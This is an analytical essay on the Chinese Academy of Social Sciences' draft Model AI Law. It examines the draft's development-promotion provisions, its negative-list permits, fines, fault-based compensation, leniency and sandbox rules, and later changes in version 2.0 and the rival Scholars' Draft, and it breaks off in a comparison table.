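# Liability and the promotion of AI development in the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' Model AI Law

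## August 2023: the draft, its aims and its support for AI development

The Model AI Law (人工智能示范法) is a proposal by legal scholars for a Chinese statute on artificial intelligence. No legislature has adopted it, so it is not binding. Zhou Hui, deputy director of the cyber and information law office at the Institute of Law of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), led the team, which published version 1.0 in August 2023 and planned to keep revising it. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, dates version 1.1 to September 2023 and version 2.0 to April 2024. A version 3.0 came later. By version 2.0, the team had grown to include experts from 20 academies and universities and one company, some of them government advisers on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024).

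The State Council, China's cabinet, prompted the draft by including an AI law in its legislative programme for 2023, published that June. The programme's annex, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), lists 17 bills for submission to the national legislature and names a ministry or agency to draft each one. The AI law comes 25th of 34 on a second list, of bills that the government was only "preparing" to submit, which names no drafting bodies.

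Scholars sometimes write a complete draft law of their own at this stage, hoping that official drafters will borrow from it. In *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, a forum of short commentaries, Webster and Zhou recall that another CASS team drafted a personal information law in 2005 at the request of a government office. The project then stalled for years, and little of that draft is visible in the law that took effect in 2021. Wang and colleagues cite the same law as proof that experts have substantially shaped Chinese legislation. These accounts can both be true, since scholars may advise on a bill even when little of their own draft is used, but the precedent gives little reason to expect official drafters to keep the Model AI Law's wording.

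Version 1.0 has 73 articles in seven chapters. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) contains the Chinese text and an English translation. The draft divides the people it covers into three roles. A developer (研发者) designs, trains, tests or optimises AI. A provider (提供者) offers AI, or technical support for it, commercially or to the public. A user (使用者) uses AI according to its nature and purpose. The Chinese text defines developers as those who do only research and development, so a company that trains a model and also sells access to it seems to count as a provider.

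A new regulator, the National AI Office, would be in charge of both AI development and AI management. It would keep a negative list of AI products and services that nobody may develop or provide without a permit. Providers of services outside the list would only have to register them with the regulator, a process called filing, within ten working days of starting to offer them.

The National People's Congress' *Civil Code of China* (2020) gave the drafters three rules to choose from for harm to individuals. Under ordinary fault liability, the injured person must prove that the defendant was at fault. Under presumed fault liability, the defendant pays unless it proves that it was not at fault. Under no-fault liability, the defendant pays either way. Courts may apply the second and third rules only where a law provides for them, and Version 1.0 would provide for presumed fault.

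### The balance, as the drafters worded it

Article 1 states that the law aims to regulate the development, provision and use of AI, protect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations, and serve China's sovereignty, development and security. It also aims for the "safe development" of AI. Article 3 turns this aim into a governing principle, under which the state is to coordinate development and security, combine the promotion of innovation with governance according to law, and practise "inclusive and prudent" regulation, a stock phrase in Chinese economic policy for giving new industries some room before regulating them strictly. Under Article 10, the state supports AI infrastructure, promotes the open sharing of public computing power and public data, protects intellectual property in AI, and "explores" new intellectual property rules suited to it.

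The word 安全, which is set against "development", means both safety and security. The translators rendered it as "safety", "security" or "safety/security", depending on context. It covers a wide range of concerns, from a chatbot that gives dangerous advice to an attack on a power grid or a threat to social stability.

Article 3 does not rank the two aims, and it contains no proportionality test and no rule on who must prove what. This leaves a regulator without guidance when the aims conflict. For example, if a provider's diagnostic software works well but has a flaw that could let an intruder read patients' files, shutting it down would protect the files but delay diagnoses. Article 54 gives some guidance. A company may keep operating if it promises to fix the problem by a deadline and can effectively prevent harm in the meantime, but the regulator may still order a suspension if it believes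 that the activity may cause harm. The default therefore favours development, but "may cause harm" is a very low threshold for overriding it.

The drafters were firmer in the explanatory note they published with the text. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which arranged the translation, writes in the forum that the note treats safety as the bottom line. Article 3 does not include that priority. Zhou Hui's own later contribution to a journal symposium on whether China needs an AI law, *人工智能法* by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), suggests why. Zhou Hui writes that high-quality development should promote high-level security and that high-level security should protect high-quality development. On that view, the two aims always support each other, so the law needs no rule for conflicts between them.

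Since 安全 includes national security, falling behind in AI can count as a security problem. Zhang Linghan, writing in the same symposium about a rival draft by other scholars, borrows a line from a newspaper report of Premier Li Qiang's talks with German business leaders, that not developing is the greatest insecurity. Under the wording of version 1.0, an official who accepts this view can justify almost any degree of leniency in the name of security, while one who starts from the bottom line can justify almost any degree of control.

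Several of the forum's contributors expected the negative list to determine the balance between the draft's aims in practice. Jason Zhou thought that the balance would depend on exactly what regulators put on the list. Mingli Shi warned that a long or vague list could hold back the technology, even though the drafters designed the list to avoid that, and noted that the draft lacked criteria. Article 23 does contain some criteria, but Shi's complaint still has force because they do not weigh one aim against the other. The regulator is to consider how important AI is in economic and social development, and how much harm would follow if someone attacked, tampered with, destroyed or illegally used it. The first factor reads most naturally as a reason for more control over important systems. The second covers attack and misuse but leaves out systems that hurt people simply by working badly. The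 article also does not require the regulator to consider what society would lose if a useful product had to wait for a permit.

### What Articles 15 to 22 would oblige anyone to do

Chapter 2 of version 1.0 contains the promises to support AI development. In Chinese statutes, the word 应当, roughly "shall", creates an obligation, and it appears only once in the chapter.

| Article | Who is to act | What they are to do | Legal force |
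|---|---|---|---|
| 15, planning | The state; governments at provincial level and above | Carry out the national AI plan; include AI in economic and social plans; write separate AI plans "as needed" | A duty to include AI in general plans; discretion over separate ones |
| 16, compute | The state; universities, institutes, companies | Expand the national data-centre system; issue rules on the supply of public compute; build infrastructure and open-source platforms | A commitment by the state with no deadline; encouragement for the others |
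| 17, algorithms and foundation models | The state | Support new algorithms; strengthen the legal protection of foundation models | Statement of policy |
| 18, data | The state; companies and others | Support databases for AI; widen the supply of public data; develop data products | Statement of policy; encouragement for the others |
| 19, industry | Nobody named | Speed key technologies into use; run pilots; build industrial clusters | Statement of policy |
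| 20, talent | The state; universities, institutes, companies | Set up AI degrees; do basic research; reform how projects and people are evaluated | Support and encouragement |
| 21, funding | Local governments and departments; private investors | Use state investment funds for core areas of AI; invest | Encouragement |
| 22, public sector | State agencies, public institutions, state-owned companies | Try AI first in public services; give priority to safe and reliable AI when buying | Encouragement |

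The only duty is on governments at the provincial level and above, which must include AI in their economic and social development plans. The national plan in Article 15 dates from 2017 and aims for a world-leading position by 2030, so version 1.0 mostly puts existing policy into law.

Article 22 encourages the purchase of safe and reliable AI but does not require it. The English translation, "priority should be given", could easily be read as a second duty, but in the Chinese the verb "encourage" also governs the purchasing clause. A ministry that ignored AI suppliers altogether would not break any rule. The translation of Article 16, by contrast, understates the commitment. In the English, the state introduces "measures" for supplying public compute, which could mean any step, but the Chinese word, 办法, is the usual title for a formal set of rules. This is the most definite promise in the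 chapter after the planning duty, though it would have been stronger with a date and the name of the office that must write the rules.

Other provisions are even vaguer. Several sentences in Article 19 call for accelerating or promoting something but have no grammatical subject, so they don't specify who must do it. One sentence in Article 17 would strengthen the protection of foundation models (large models that other companies adapt to many uses) "in accordance with law", but doesn't specify whether that means copyright, trade secrets or something new. Article 43 would place six obligations on the developers of these models, including requirements to have an outside body supervise the work and to produce a yearly social responsibility report.

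Chapter 2 sets no budget or quota, such as a share of public compute for small companies, and it offers no remedy to a company that receives no support. Article 70 allows higher authorities to correct a state body that fails in its duties and to discipline the officials responsible, but only where the body has a specific duty. The article could apply to a province that left AI out of its plan, but it could hardly apply to one that included AI and then spent nothing on it.

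Version 1.0's lack of detail can be defended, because AI changes quickly and a quota fixed in 2023 might be out of date by 2025. Two contributors to the 2024 symposium, Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and Zheng Zhifeng of Southwest University of Political Science and Law, think that an AI law should be, or probably will be, broad rather than detailed. Zheng would leave unsettled questions about data and compute to later, separate laws. In the same symposium, Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue of Beihang University argue that legislation should spell out the government's statutory responsibility for promoting basic algorithms, because markets undersupply them. Version 1.0 is much closer to the first view, but it is less specific than that view requires. It could have named a responsible office and a deadline without fixing any technical detail.

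### A start-up looking for compute and data

A dozen engineers in Chengdu might want to train a model that summarises medical records. They might have the money to rent processors for a month but no records to train the model on.

Article 16 would not at first entitle the start-up to anything. If the state issued rules on public compute that set out who qualifies and how to apply, the start-up could claim whatever those rules granted. Until then, its access would depend on whether a public computing platform existed, had spare capacity and would accept a small medical company. The article also envisages a market in computing resources, where the start-up could pay for access.

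Under Article 18, a developer seeking medical data could use public data that an agency had chosen to release, but it could not make a health bureau open a dataset or ask a court to order its release. The databases that the state "supports" might not include medical ones. Private holders of data are only encouraged to share it. On copyright, Article 10 just has the state explore new rules; exceptions for training data appear in later versions of the draft.

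Cheng reports from industry research that Chinese developers trained their large models mostly on foreign open-source datasets, and that domestic datasets were built slowly, mainly from local government portals and major news sites. Small companies were generally behind in compute, data and recruitment. Chapter 2 of version 1.0 has no separate provisions for them.

Version 1.0 requires the start-up to test the model for security before launch, file within ten working days of starting the service, and carry out an audit at least every two years. If the regulator put medical AI on the negative list, the engineers would also need a permit before they began development. Article 25 requires applicants to have suitable premises, facilities and funding already, so the start-up would have to secure computing power before it had permission to use it. Under Article 27, the regulator must decide on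 a complete application within 45 days, with one possible extension of ten days. This deadline, which is in the licensing chapter, is a firmer entitlement than anything in the promotion chapter.

### Shenzhen's enacted version

The Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress' *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例* (2022), a regulation on promoting the AI industry, had been in force since 1 November 2022, and the CASS team evidently knew it well. The sentence in the draft's Article 16 that encourages universities, institutes and companies to build compute infrastructure, open-source platforms and open-source communities matches Shenzhen's Article 34 almost word for word. The draft's Article 21, on funding, closely follows Shenzhen's Article 55.

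The differences are in what the drafters left behind. Shenzhen's Article 34 names the facilities whose computing power is to be opened up, the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen and Pengcheng Cloud Brain, and gives the purpose as cutting companies' development costs. Its Article 55 adds credit guarantees for AI start-ups. Above all, the regulation uses 应当 freely, and with a named office attached:

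- The finance department must increase spending on science and technology innovation (Article 19).
- The city government must build an open platform for public data, with a catalogue and rules for sharing (Article 31).
- State agencies and public enterprises must be among the first to use AI products (Article 38), where version 1.0 only encourages them.
- The industry department must regularly publish a list of the uses for which the city wants AI (Article 43), and must report every year on how far it has carried out its AI plan (Article 62).

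In Shenzhen, the Chengdu engineers still could not sue for processors or hospital records, because the city's regulation also sets no sums and gives companies no claim. But they could consult a catalogue of data, respond to a published request and, if neither appeared, know which office had failed to act. Wang and colleagues criticise local AI regulations, which they say mostly repeat existing provisions and introduce no new legal norms. That is fair about companies' obligations, but it understates the importance of the duties Shenzhen placed on its own departments, which the national draft lacks. A city can name its offices more easily than scholars can assign work to a ministry, or to a National AI Office that does not exist. Even so, the draft gives that office a long list of regulatory tasks in Article 51, and could have included the compute rules among them.

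The forum's contributors did not discuss Articles 15 to 22, and those who mentioned promotion looked for it in the rules for companies. Johanna Costigan relayed an argument from Wang Jun, one of the drafters, that consumers' distrust was limiting the growth of the AI industry and that "clear and specified obligations" would improve the business environment. If Wang Jun is right, the chapters on duties and liability may do more for the industry than the chapter on support. This would not hold for a group that Qiheng Chen pointed to, researchers who release open-source models and lack the means to meet continuing compliance requirements. Article 16 encourages them to build open-source platforms, but Chapter 4 gives them the same duties as a commercial company.

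## The first version's liability chapter: fines, compensation and prosecution

Chapter 6 of version 1.0, Articles 61 to 70, sets out the consequences for a company that neglects its duties, from an order to fix the problem to criminal prosecution. The drafters took much of the chapter from China's privacy statute, which DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021) gives in English and Chinese. They often kept whole sentences, so their changes are probably deliberate.

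### From a correction order to 4% of revenue

Article 61 is the general rule on administrative penalties, which a regulator imposes without going to court. If a developer or provider breaches one of the duties it covers, the AI authority (the National AI Office in version 1.0) issues a warning, confiscates any illegal gains, and orders the company to correct the breach and to suspend or end the service. The authority fines the company up to RMB 1 million only if the company refuses to correct the breach. The managers and staff directly responsible each pay a fine of RMB 10,000 to RMB 100,000, though the punctuation leaves it unclear whether they pay only after a refusal.

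In serious cases, the authority fines the company up to RMB 50 million or up to 4% of the previous year's revenue, even without a prior refusal by the company. It may also halt the company's business and ask other departments to revoke its licences. The personal fines rise tenfold, to between RMB 100,000 and RMB 1 million. Article 61 doesn't define "serious" or specify which of the two ceilings applies to which company. If the authority may choose, as the "or" suggests, RMB 50 million is the higher ceiling for any company whose revenue was below RMB 1.25 billion.

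Article 63 sets a separate penalty for developing or providing AI on the negative list without a permit, or beyond the permit's scope. The authority orders the company to stop and fines it up to 4% of the previous year's revenue, with no fixed sum as an alternative.

| Revenue in the previous year | Highest fine for a serious breach (Article 61) | Highest fine for acting without a permit (Article 63) | Highest fine under the Personal Information Protection Law |
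|---|---|---|---|
| None | RMB 50 million | Nothing | RMB 50 million |
| RMB 100 million | RMB 50 million | RMB 4 million | RMB 50 million |
| RMB 1.25 billion | RMB 50 million | RMB 50 million | RMB 62.5 million |
| RMB 10 billion | RMB 400 million | RMB 400 million | RMB 500 million |

A company with revenue of RMB 10 billion could be fined at most RMB 1 million, or 0.01% of its revenue, for refusing a correction order, but up to RMB 400 million for a serious breach. The size of a large company's fine therefore depends mostly on whether its breach counts as "serious", which the first version does not define.

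If the start-up in Chengdu had no revenue last year and trained a model on the negative list without a permit, its maximum fine would be zero, because the cap is 4% of last year's revenue. Only the order to stop would have any force. But the same start-up could owe up to RMB 50 million for a serious failure to keep risk records. This is backwards, because the negative list covers the AI that worries the drafters most. The authority might be able to fine the start-up under Article 61 instead, since a developer without a permit would probably also lack the quality management system that Article 42 requires for AI on the list. It would be simpler to add a fixed sum to Article 63.

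Under Article 64, a provider that obtains its filing with false documents loses the filing and, in serious cases, pays a fine of between RMB 10,000 and RMB 100,000. This is similarly odd, because a provider that never files, and refuses to do so when ordered, could pay up to RMB 1 million under Article 61. Under Article 65, violations of any kind also go on the offender's public credit record.

Article 62 lists what the authority must consider when it sets a fine:

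- how serious and lasting the violation was, and how much damage it did;
- whether the company acted intentionally or negligently;
- whether it limited the damage and notified the authority;
- whether it had taken reasonable measures to manage risks, and followed standards or obtained certification;
- its previous violations, and any factors in other laws.

These factors favor careful companies, but the article gives them no weights, so a company cannot use them to predict whether its fine will be closer to RMB 5 million or RMB 300 million. They also omit the company's ability to pay and the public benefit of its product. Article 62 also allows a fine in place of a correction order. This is hard to reconcile with Article 61, which allows a fine for an ordinary breach only after the company has disobeyed a correction order.

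Version 1.0 sets the percentage at 4%, down from 5% in the privacy statute, and omits that statute's power to ban the managers responsible from senior posts for a time. It also leaves out the privacy regulators' specific powers to copy records, inspect premises and seize equipment. It makes the AI authority responsible for investigating and dealing with violations, and lets it impose heavy fines, but gives it few stated means of gathering the evidence for them. In Webster and Zhou's forum, Mingli Shi argued that a new office would need explicit powers of investigation and enforcement to avoid being one more regulator among many.

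### Cross-references to the wrong articles

Article 61 sets penalties for breaches of Articles 34 to 51. This range leaves out Article 33, which requires companies to test AI for security before launch and keep it safe throughout its life. It also includes Article 51, which companies cannot breach because it lists the AI authority's tasks. The chapter on companies' duties runs from Article 33 to Article 50, so the drafters probably meant to cite that range.

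Article 63 cites Article 32 as the source of the permit requirement, but the requirement is in Article 24. Article 32 lets members of the public ask the authority for clarification about AI on the negative list. Article 64 also has a wrong cross-reference, in a paragraph that is missing from the English translation. That paragraph deals with providers that close a service without cancelling their filing, and it cites Article 42 for a duty that is in Article 49.

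The Chinese text that DigiChina published has the same wrong numbers, so the translators did not introduce them. A single late renumbering cannot explain them either, because the number in Article 61 is too high by one and the number in Article 63 is too high by eight, while the number in Article 64 is too low by seven. Article 63 also uses 本规定 ("these provisions"), a phrase that belongs in a ministry's regulation, instead of 本法 ("this Law"). The drafters most likely combined passages from different texts and did not check the numbers. The team issued version 1.1 only weeks later. *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin, lists the allocation of legal liability as one of its subjects but does not mention any corrections to the numbering.

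If a legislature enacted version 1.0 as written, a company that skipped security testing could argue that no article allowed a fine. To fine it, the authority would have to rely on overlapping duties, such as the duty in Article 38 to identify and control risks before launch. Even the corrected range would leave out Article 14, which bans subversive and violent content, among other things, so the authority would need other laws to punish violations of that article.

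### What an injured patient would have to prove

Suppose a hospital uses the Chengdu company's software to summarise medical records. A summary leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy, a doctor relies on it and prescribes penicillin, and the patient becomes seriously ill. The company is a provider and the hospital is a user. The patient could sue the company under Article 66, which makes developers and providers pay for harm unless they prove they were not at fault.

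Article 66 shifts the burden of proof only for fault. The patient would still have to prove everything else, including that the company had failed to perform a duty under the law. The equivalent rule in the privacy statute, Article 69, does not require proof of such a failure.

| Point in dispute | Article 66 of version 1.0 | Article 69 of the Personal Information Protection Law |
|---|---|---|
| Infringement of the person's rights, and resulting damage | The injured person proves it | The injured person proves it |
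| Breach of a duty under the law | The injured person proves it | Not an element |
| Fault | The defendant must disprove it | The defendant must disprove it |
| Amount | The loss or the defendant's gain; if both are hard to determine, the court decides on the facts | The same |

An official English translation of Article 69, reproduced by China Justice Observer, omits the requirement of damage, but the Chinese text beside it includes it (造成损害). The two laws therefore differ on breach of duty, which makes version 1.0 considerably more favorable to defendants. Under version 1.0, the patient would have to find out what the company did wrong, while someone whose data leaked can sue under Article 69 without knowing this.

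How hard it would be to prove a breach depends on which duty the patient invoked. Article 38 requires providers to take "reasonable and necessary" measures against risks, so the patient would need to show what the company had done and why it was inadequate. Article 33 is much stricter, requiring developers and providers to ensure that AI runs safely and stably throughout its life and serves its intended purpose. If a court took this literally, the missing allergy would itself prove a breach, and the company would have to prove that it was not at fault. The draft does not settle which article should prevail if the patient cites Article 33 and the company cites Article 38.

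The patient would also need evidence. Providers must keep their risk records for at least three years and keep the logs their products generate, but the draft doesn't entitle an injured person to see either. Article 36 lets users demand an explanation of decisions that greatly affect individuals' rights. Here the user is the hospital, which may not want to help. In *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, Wu (2026) opposes extending presumed fault too far, but thinks that transparency duties and rules on disclosing evidence can make the victim's task easier. Version 1.0 has transparency duties but no disclosure rule for lawsuits.

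Once the patient had proved a breach, the company would be presumed at fault unless it could show that it had been careful. A company that had skipped a required test could hardly do so. But Article 66 doesn't expressly require the breach to have caused the harm, so even forgetting to display a filing number would be enough to trigger the presumption. The provider could then escape liability by showing that it had taken proper care with the software. The defence therefore matters most when the breach had nothing to do with the injury, or when the company had a good excuse, such as having been deceived by a supplier.

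If the company had performed all of its duties and the software still left out the allergy, Article 66 would not apply. The patient would have to prove fault under the Civil Code or argue that the software was a defective product. Product liability would not require proof of the maker's fault, but courts would first have to accept that software, or the text it generates, is a product. Version 1.0 does not address this question. *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* (2024), a Chinese law article on product liability for AI, argues that a product need not be tangible and that AI-generated information could qualify.

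The rule on damages suits privacy cases better than injury cases. When a company sells someone's data, the loss may be hard to measure, but the company's gain is often known. In the penicillin case, the company may have earned a few yuan from the summary while the patient's treatment cost RMB 200,000, so only the loss makes sense as a measure. The article does not specify who chooses between loss and gain, and it provides no punitive damages. It is also inconsistent about who can claim. Its first paragraph covers only the rights of individuals (个人), while its second also mentions organisations' losses.

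Chinese scholars disagree about whether one rule of fault should cover all AI. *人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计* (2024), an article on who should answer for harm from AI applications, proposes no-fault liability for high-risk AI, presumed fault for limited-risk AI and ordinary fault for the rest. Xu Rongling, of an internet law institute in Hangzhou, argues in *人工智能侵权立法中的归责逻辑冲突与矫正* (2025) that grading civil liability by risk confuses administrative law with tort law, and that the rule should depend on which of the victim's rights is at stake. Version 1.0 avoids this grading by applying a single rule of fault, but it makes compensation depend on breaches of regulatory duties, and more of those duties apply to AI on the negative list. Victims of such AI can therefore point to more possible breaches, so some grading by risk returns indirectly.

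### Dividing responsibility along the supply chain

The Chengdu company may have built its software on a larger developer's foundation model, and the omission could have come from the model, the company's changes to it or the hospital's use of it. Article 7 makes those who develop, provide and use AI each responsible for their own activities, but this principle helps only if someone can find out whose activity caused the harm.

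Under Article 33, developers and providers would have to be able to trace an accident to its source. Under Article 34, a provider would have to notify the model's developer of a security incident or defect, and the developer would have to evaluate it immediately. If the flaw dated from the development stage, the developer would have to warn its other providers and suspend the product until it had dealt with the problem. These notices would leave a written record of who knew what and when. Article 38 would also require developers to cooperate by supplying their risk records. But the three-year record-keeping rule in the paragraph on developers names providers, probably by mistake, so it doesn't require developers to keep their own records for any particular period.

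Qiheng Chen, writing in the forum, welcomed these duties because they would stop developers from using contract terms or the pretext of protecting business secrets to avoid responsibility. Chen seems right about contracts but is too optimistic about secrets, because Article 38 requires a developer to share its records only if trade secrets stay protected. A developer could use this condition to withhold the test results that the patient or the Chengdu company needed.

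Article 66 names developers and providers together, but no article specifies whether each owes the full amount of damages or only a share. By contrast, Article 20 of the privacy statute makes companies that jointly handle personal information jointly and severally liable for harm, so a victim can recover everything from any one of them. Without such a rule, the Civil Code would apply. If the developer and the provider had acted separately, each would normally pay according to its responsibility, or equally if the court could not work out the shares. The patient might then have to pursue both companies, and would lose part of the money if either was insolvent.

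Article 66 does not mention users, so the patient could not use it against the hospital, though the hospital would still be liable under other laws if it had been careless. The rival scholars' draft of March 2024, translated in CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*, includes users among those who may be liable for misuse.

Under the privacy statute, a hospital that decides how to use its patients' records is the main responsible party, and a software company that processes them on its behalf has lighter duties. Version 1.0 places most of the duties on the software company and treats the hospital only as a user. If a faulty summary also leaked a patient's records, the main burden could therefore fall on the hospital under the privacy statute and on the software company under version 1.0. Companies would probably settle much of this in their contracts, and Hunter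 Dorwart of the law firm Bird & Bird predicted in the forum that the new roles would complicate those negotiations.

### Public interest suits and criminal charges

If a shopping assistant overcharged a million people by RMB 5 each, the provider would gain RMB 5 million, but hardly anyone would sue over so small a loss. Article 67 allows public prosecutors, consumer organisations designated by law and organisations chosen by the AI authority to sue when a provider breaks the law and infringes the rights of many individuals. The article closely follows the privacy statute. Because the AI authority chooses which other organisations may sue, the article is less useful as a check on the authority. It covers only the provision of AI, so a company that only developed the faulty system could not be sued under it. It also sets no rule for distributing any money the court awards.

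Article 68 links the draft to criminal law without creating any new crime. If a violation also breaches public order law, the police may impose penalties, which in China can include short periods of detention without a criminal trial. Prosecutors may bring charges only if the violation is a crime under existing criminal law. Training a model without a permit is not a crime under version 1.0, however dangerous the model. Because Article 63 also lacks a fixed fine, the penalties for a new company that ignores the permit system are weak.

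### How a company could avoid punishment

Three articles, including Articles 55 and 56, would let companies avoid some of these consequences. Under Article 55, the AI authority would list minor violations that it will not penalise, and respond to them with criticism, guidance and meetings instead. Under Article 56, it would set up a regulatory sandbox, where companies test products under supervision and with some relief from the usual rules. The authority would publish the entry conditions, the participants' obligations and how their liability could be reduced or removed. The English translation uses "should" in both articles, but the Chinese text does not use the equivalent word, 应当, so the authority would have no clear duty to do either.

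Article 69 is the chapter's most lenient provision. If a company faces administrative liability and an evaluation finds its compliance system effective, its violation counts as minor and the company is exempt from punishment. If the violation is a crime, the company enters a pilot programme under which prosecutors treat companies leniently if they reform. The prosecutors may then decline to approve arrests, drop the case or recommend a lighter sentence. They have discretion over this, but the administrative exemption appears to be automatic once the company passes the evaluation.

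There is a good case for some leniency. Many of the draft's duties are vague, and a company could break one in good faith, for example by misjudging how much explanation its users need. A fine of RMB 50 million would bankrupt most start-ups and would not repair their software, whereas a new testing process might prevent another accident. A company may also be more willing to report a defect early if doing so does not guarantee a penalty. These arguments support Article 55 well because it covers only minor violations, and anyone can check the list in advance to see what those are.

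Article 69 is harder to justify because its exemption applies however serious the violation is. A violation serious enough for a fine of RMB 400 million would count as "minor" once the company passed its evaluation. The article also does not exclude repeat offenders, name the evaluator or require the company to compensate its victims first.

The effect on incentives depends on when the compliance system has to be in place. If a proper system costs RMB 20 million and one built after the violation qualifies, a company that complies from the start always pays that amount, while a company that waits pays it only if the authority catches it. Waiting is then cheaper on average unless the company is certain to be caught, even with a maximum fine of RMB 400 million. If the system must predate the violation, this advantage disappears, because the company has to spend the money beforehand to qualify.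 The Chinese phrase, 合规建设 ("building compliance"), fits either reading, but the link to a programme for reforming offenders suggests that a system built afterwards would count.

Compensation under Article 66 would still give companies a reason to act early, since Article 69 does not affect private claims. But it would deter them less if victims struggle to prove a breach. The sandbox might weaken this deterrent further, because Article 56 does not specify whether the liability it reduces includes compensation. If compensation is included, patients who never agreed to take part in a trial could lose their claims so that a company could test its product. Limiting Article 56 to administrative penalties or requiring companies in the sandbox to carry insurance would avoid this.

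Leniency could also help a company keep its permit. Article 28 allows the authority to suspend a permit after repeated penalties, and a company that is exempted each time under Article 69 accumulates none, although major or repeated security incidents would still count against it. The last paragraph of Article 70 protects enforcement staff, including those who grant these exemptions, from blame where the law does not treat their conduct as a fault. The privacy statute's article on officials has no equivalent paragraph.

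## 2024 and 2025: exemptions, open source and a safe harbour

The CASS team released version 2.0 on 16 April 2024. It kept the negative list and the single AI authority but gave companies several new ways to reduce their duties, costs and liability. Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) highlighted the new version's additions on intellectual property and on open-source AI, which anyone may download, run and modify. A month earlier, scholars from seven institutions had published a rival text, the Scholars' Draft.

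In the 2024 symposium, Zhou Hui described version 2.0's measures mostly as things an AI law should or could contain, and did not quote the provisions. The drafters' summary in *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) is a single paragraph. Both accounts explain what the measures are for, but rarely who would qualify for them.

### Fewer filings, and relief for the diligent

Under version 2.0, a provider outside the negative list no longer has to file until its service reaches a certain number of users, and those who only do research and development outside the list never have to file. Zhou Hui explains that the drafters wanted to avoid unclear risk grades, which would raise companies' compliance costs and make it harder for them to plan.

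The threshold would help small companies most. The Chengdu start-up, which sells summaries of medical records to three hospitals, would probably not have to file anything. But the number of users is a poor measure of danger. Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong (2025) quote version 3.0's definition of a user in *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源*. It is essentially the same as version 1.0's and covers the hospital but not its patients. If each hospital counts as one user, a company with 40 customers could process two million patients' records without filing, unless the authority had put medical AI on the negative list.

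The due-diligence exemption (尽职免责) would relieve someone of liability if they did what the law required and still broke a rule or caused harm. Zhou Hui presents it as one of the liability chapter's concessions to development, but does not define diligence or say which kinds of liability it removes. If the start-up ran every required test and still missed a fault, it could show the authority its test records and ask not to be fined. This seems fair, since the company could not reasonably have prevented what happened.

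The exemption also compares well with the leniency in version 1.0, because it depends on the company's diligence before the violation. But if version 2.0 also kept the leniency, a careless company could still use it. Wang and colleagues mention exemptions for those who actively take compliance measures, but this does not make clear whether the leniency was kept.

In lawsuits for compensation, the exemption would make little difference where fault is presumed, because a company that proves it took proper care already avoids liability. It would matter much more if it applied to product liability, which does not depend on fault, because it could then remove a claim that patients may have under existing law.

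### Data, tax credits and public customers

Version 2.0 proposes both a statutory licence (法定许可) and a fair-use exception (合理使用) for training data. A developer with a statutory licence can use a work without the owner's permission but has to pay for it, while fair use requires neither permission nor payment. The choice of rule would determine whether a publisher of medical textbooks, for example, is paid, but Zhou Hui does not specify which rule would cover which works.

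Article 24 of the Scholars' Draft, in CSET's translation, treats training on copyrighted data as fair use if the use differs from the data's original purpose, does not interfere with its normal use and does not unreasonably harm the owner. The developer must still identify the source conspicuously, which would be difficult for a model trained on millions of works. Cheng Ying, who helped write the draft, argues for an exception because copyright keeps Chinese developers from assembling commercial data and good sources such as CNKI, a database of academic papers.

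*AIGC大模型数据训练版权规制的终端转向*, a Chinese law article, finds both fair use and statutory licensing flawed and proposes regulating outputs instead. If a user infringed copyright with a model, the model's provider would be liable unless the provider proved that it had taken care during training to prevent plagiarised outputs and stop repeated infringement. Authors whose works a model learned from but did not copy would receive nothing, so this proposal also favours developers.

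Version 2.0 would also reduce or waive some duties to protect personal information during research on foundation models. Some relief is practical because web pages used for training mention many people whom a developer cannot realistically contact for consent. The relief would go to those who build foundation models, so the Chengdu engineers might not qualify if they only adapted an existing model with hospital records. It matters a great deal which duties the developer could ignore, because dropping the need for consent to use a public web page is far less serious than dropping the duty to keep people's data secure.

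The tax credit fits the draft's promise of balance better than any of these exemptions, because it would reward developers and providers for spending on safety. If the credit were 20%, a company that spent RMB 5 million on safety testing would pay RMB 1 million less tax. A start-up with no profits would gain nothing unless it could claim the credit as a refund or use it in a later year. The Scholars' Draft offers tax credits to companies that run "key projects", but does not link them to safety.

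Zhou Hui also wants the law to encourage public bodies to buy open-source AI that meets national standards. Purchases would be voluntary, as in version 1.0's promotion chapter, but government contracts could provide income for companies that install and maintain free software. Separate compliance guidelines for open source would help projects that cannot afford lawyers.

Version 2.0 also proposes AI special zones, where the host city would have more autonomy in governing AI as long as it preserved the unity of national law. Companies would benefit only if the city used this autonomy to relax a rule or offer more support. Zhou Hui does not list the rules a city could change.

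Some of the additions increased control. Version 2.0 places special duties on state agencies and platform operators. Under it, the AI authority would also set up a committee of ethics experts to guide ethics reviews.

### The Scholars' Draft and "critical AI"

Article 50 of the Scholars' Draft defines a category of "critical AI" instead of using a negative list. The category includes AI used in critical infrastructure, AI that significantly affects people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain size or scale of use. Providers would register after the regulator notified them that they were in this category, but would not need a permit before starting work. Existing government departments would share the supervision.

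Wang and colleagues contrast this flexible system with the Model AI Law, which they call precautionary. All five authors' names are among the 30 credited for version 3.0, so they are apparently describing their own team's work. That connection is a reason to discount their praise for version 2.0's "pro-innovation" incentives.

"Precautionary" fairly describes the permit system but fits the penalties less well. The Scholars' Draft sets the maximum percentage fine at 5% of annual revenue, compared with 4% in version 1.0. Unlike version 1.0, it also allows punitive damages against those who knowingly ignore major safety risks and lets regulators inspect premises and seize equipment.

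The Scholars' Draft sets different compensation rules for ordinary and critical AI. Wang and colleagues describe these as ordinary fault liability for ordinary AI and presumed fault for critical AI. They write that the presumption applies to developers, but Article 85 applies it only to providers.

| | Version 1.0, Article 66 | Scholars' Draft, ordinary AI | Scholars' Draft, critical AI |
|---|---|---|---|
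| Must the injured person prove a breach of duty? | Yes | Yes | No |
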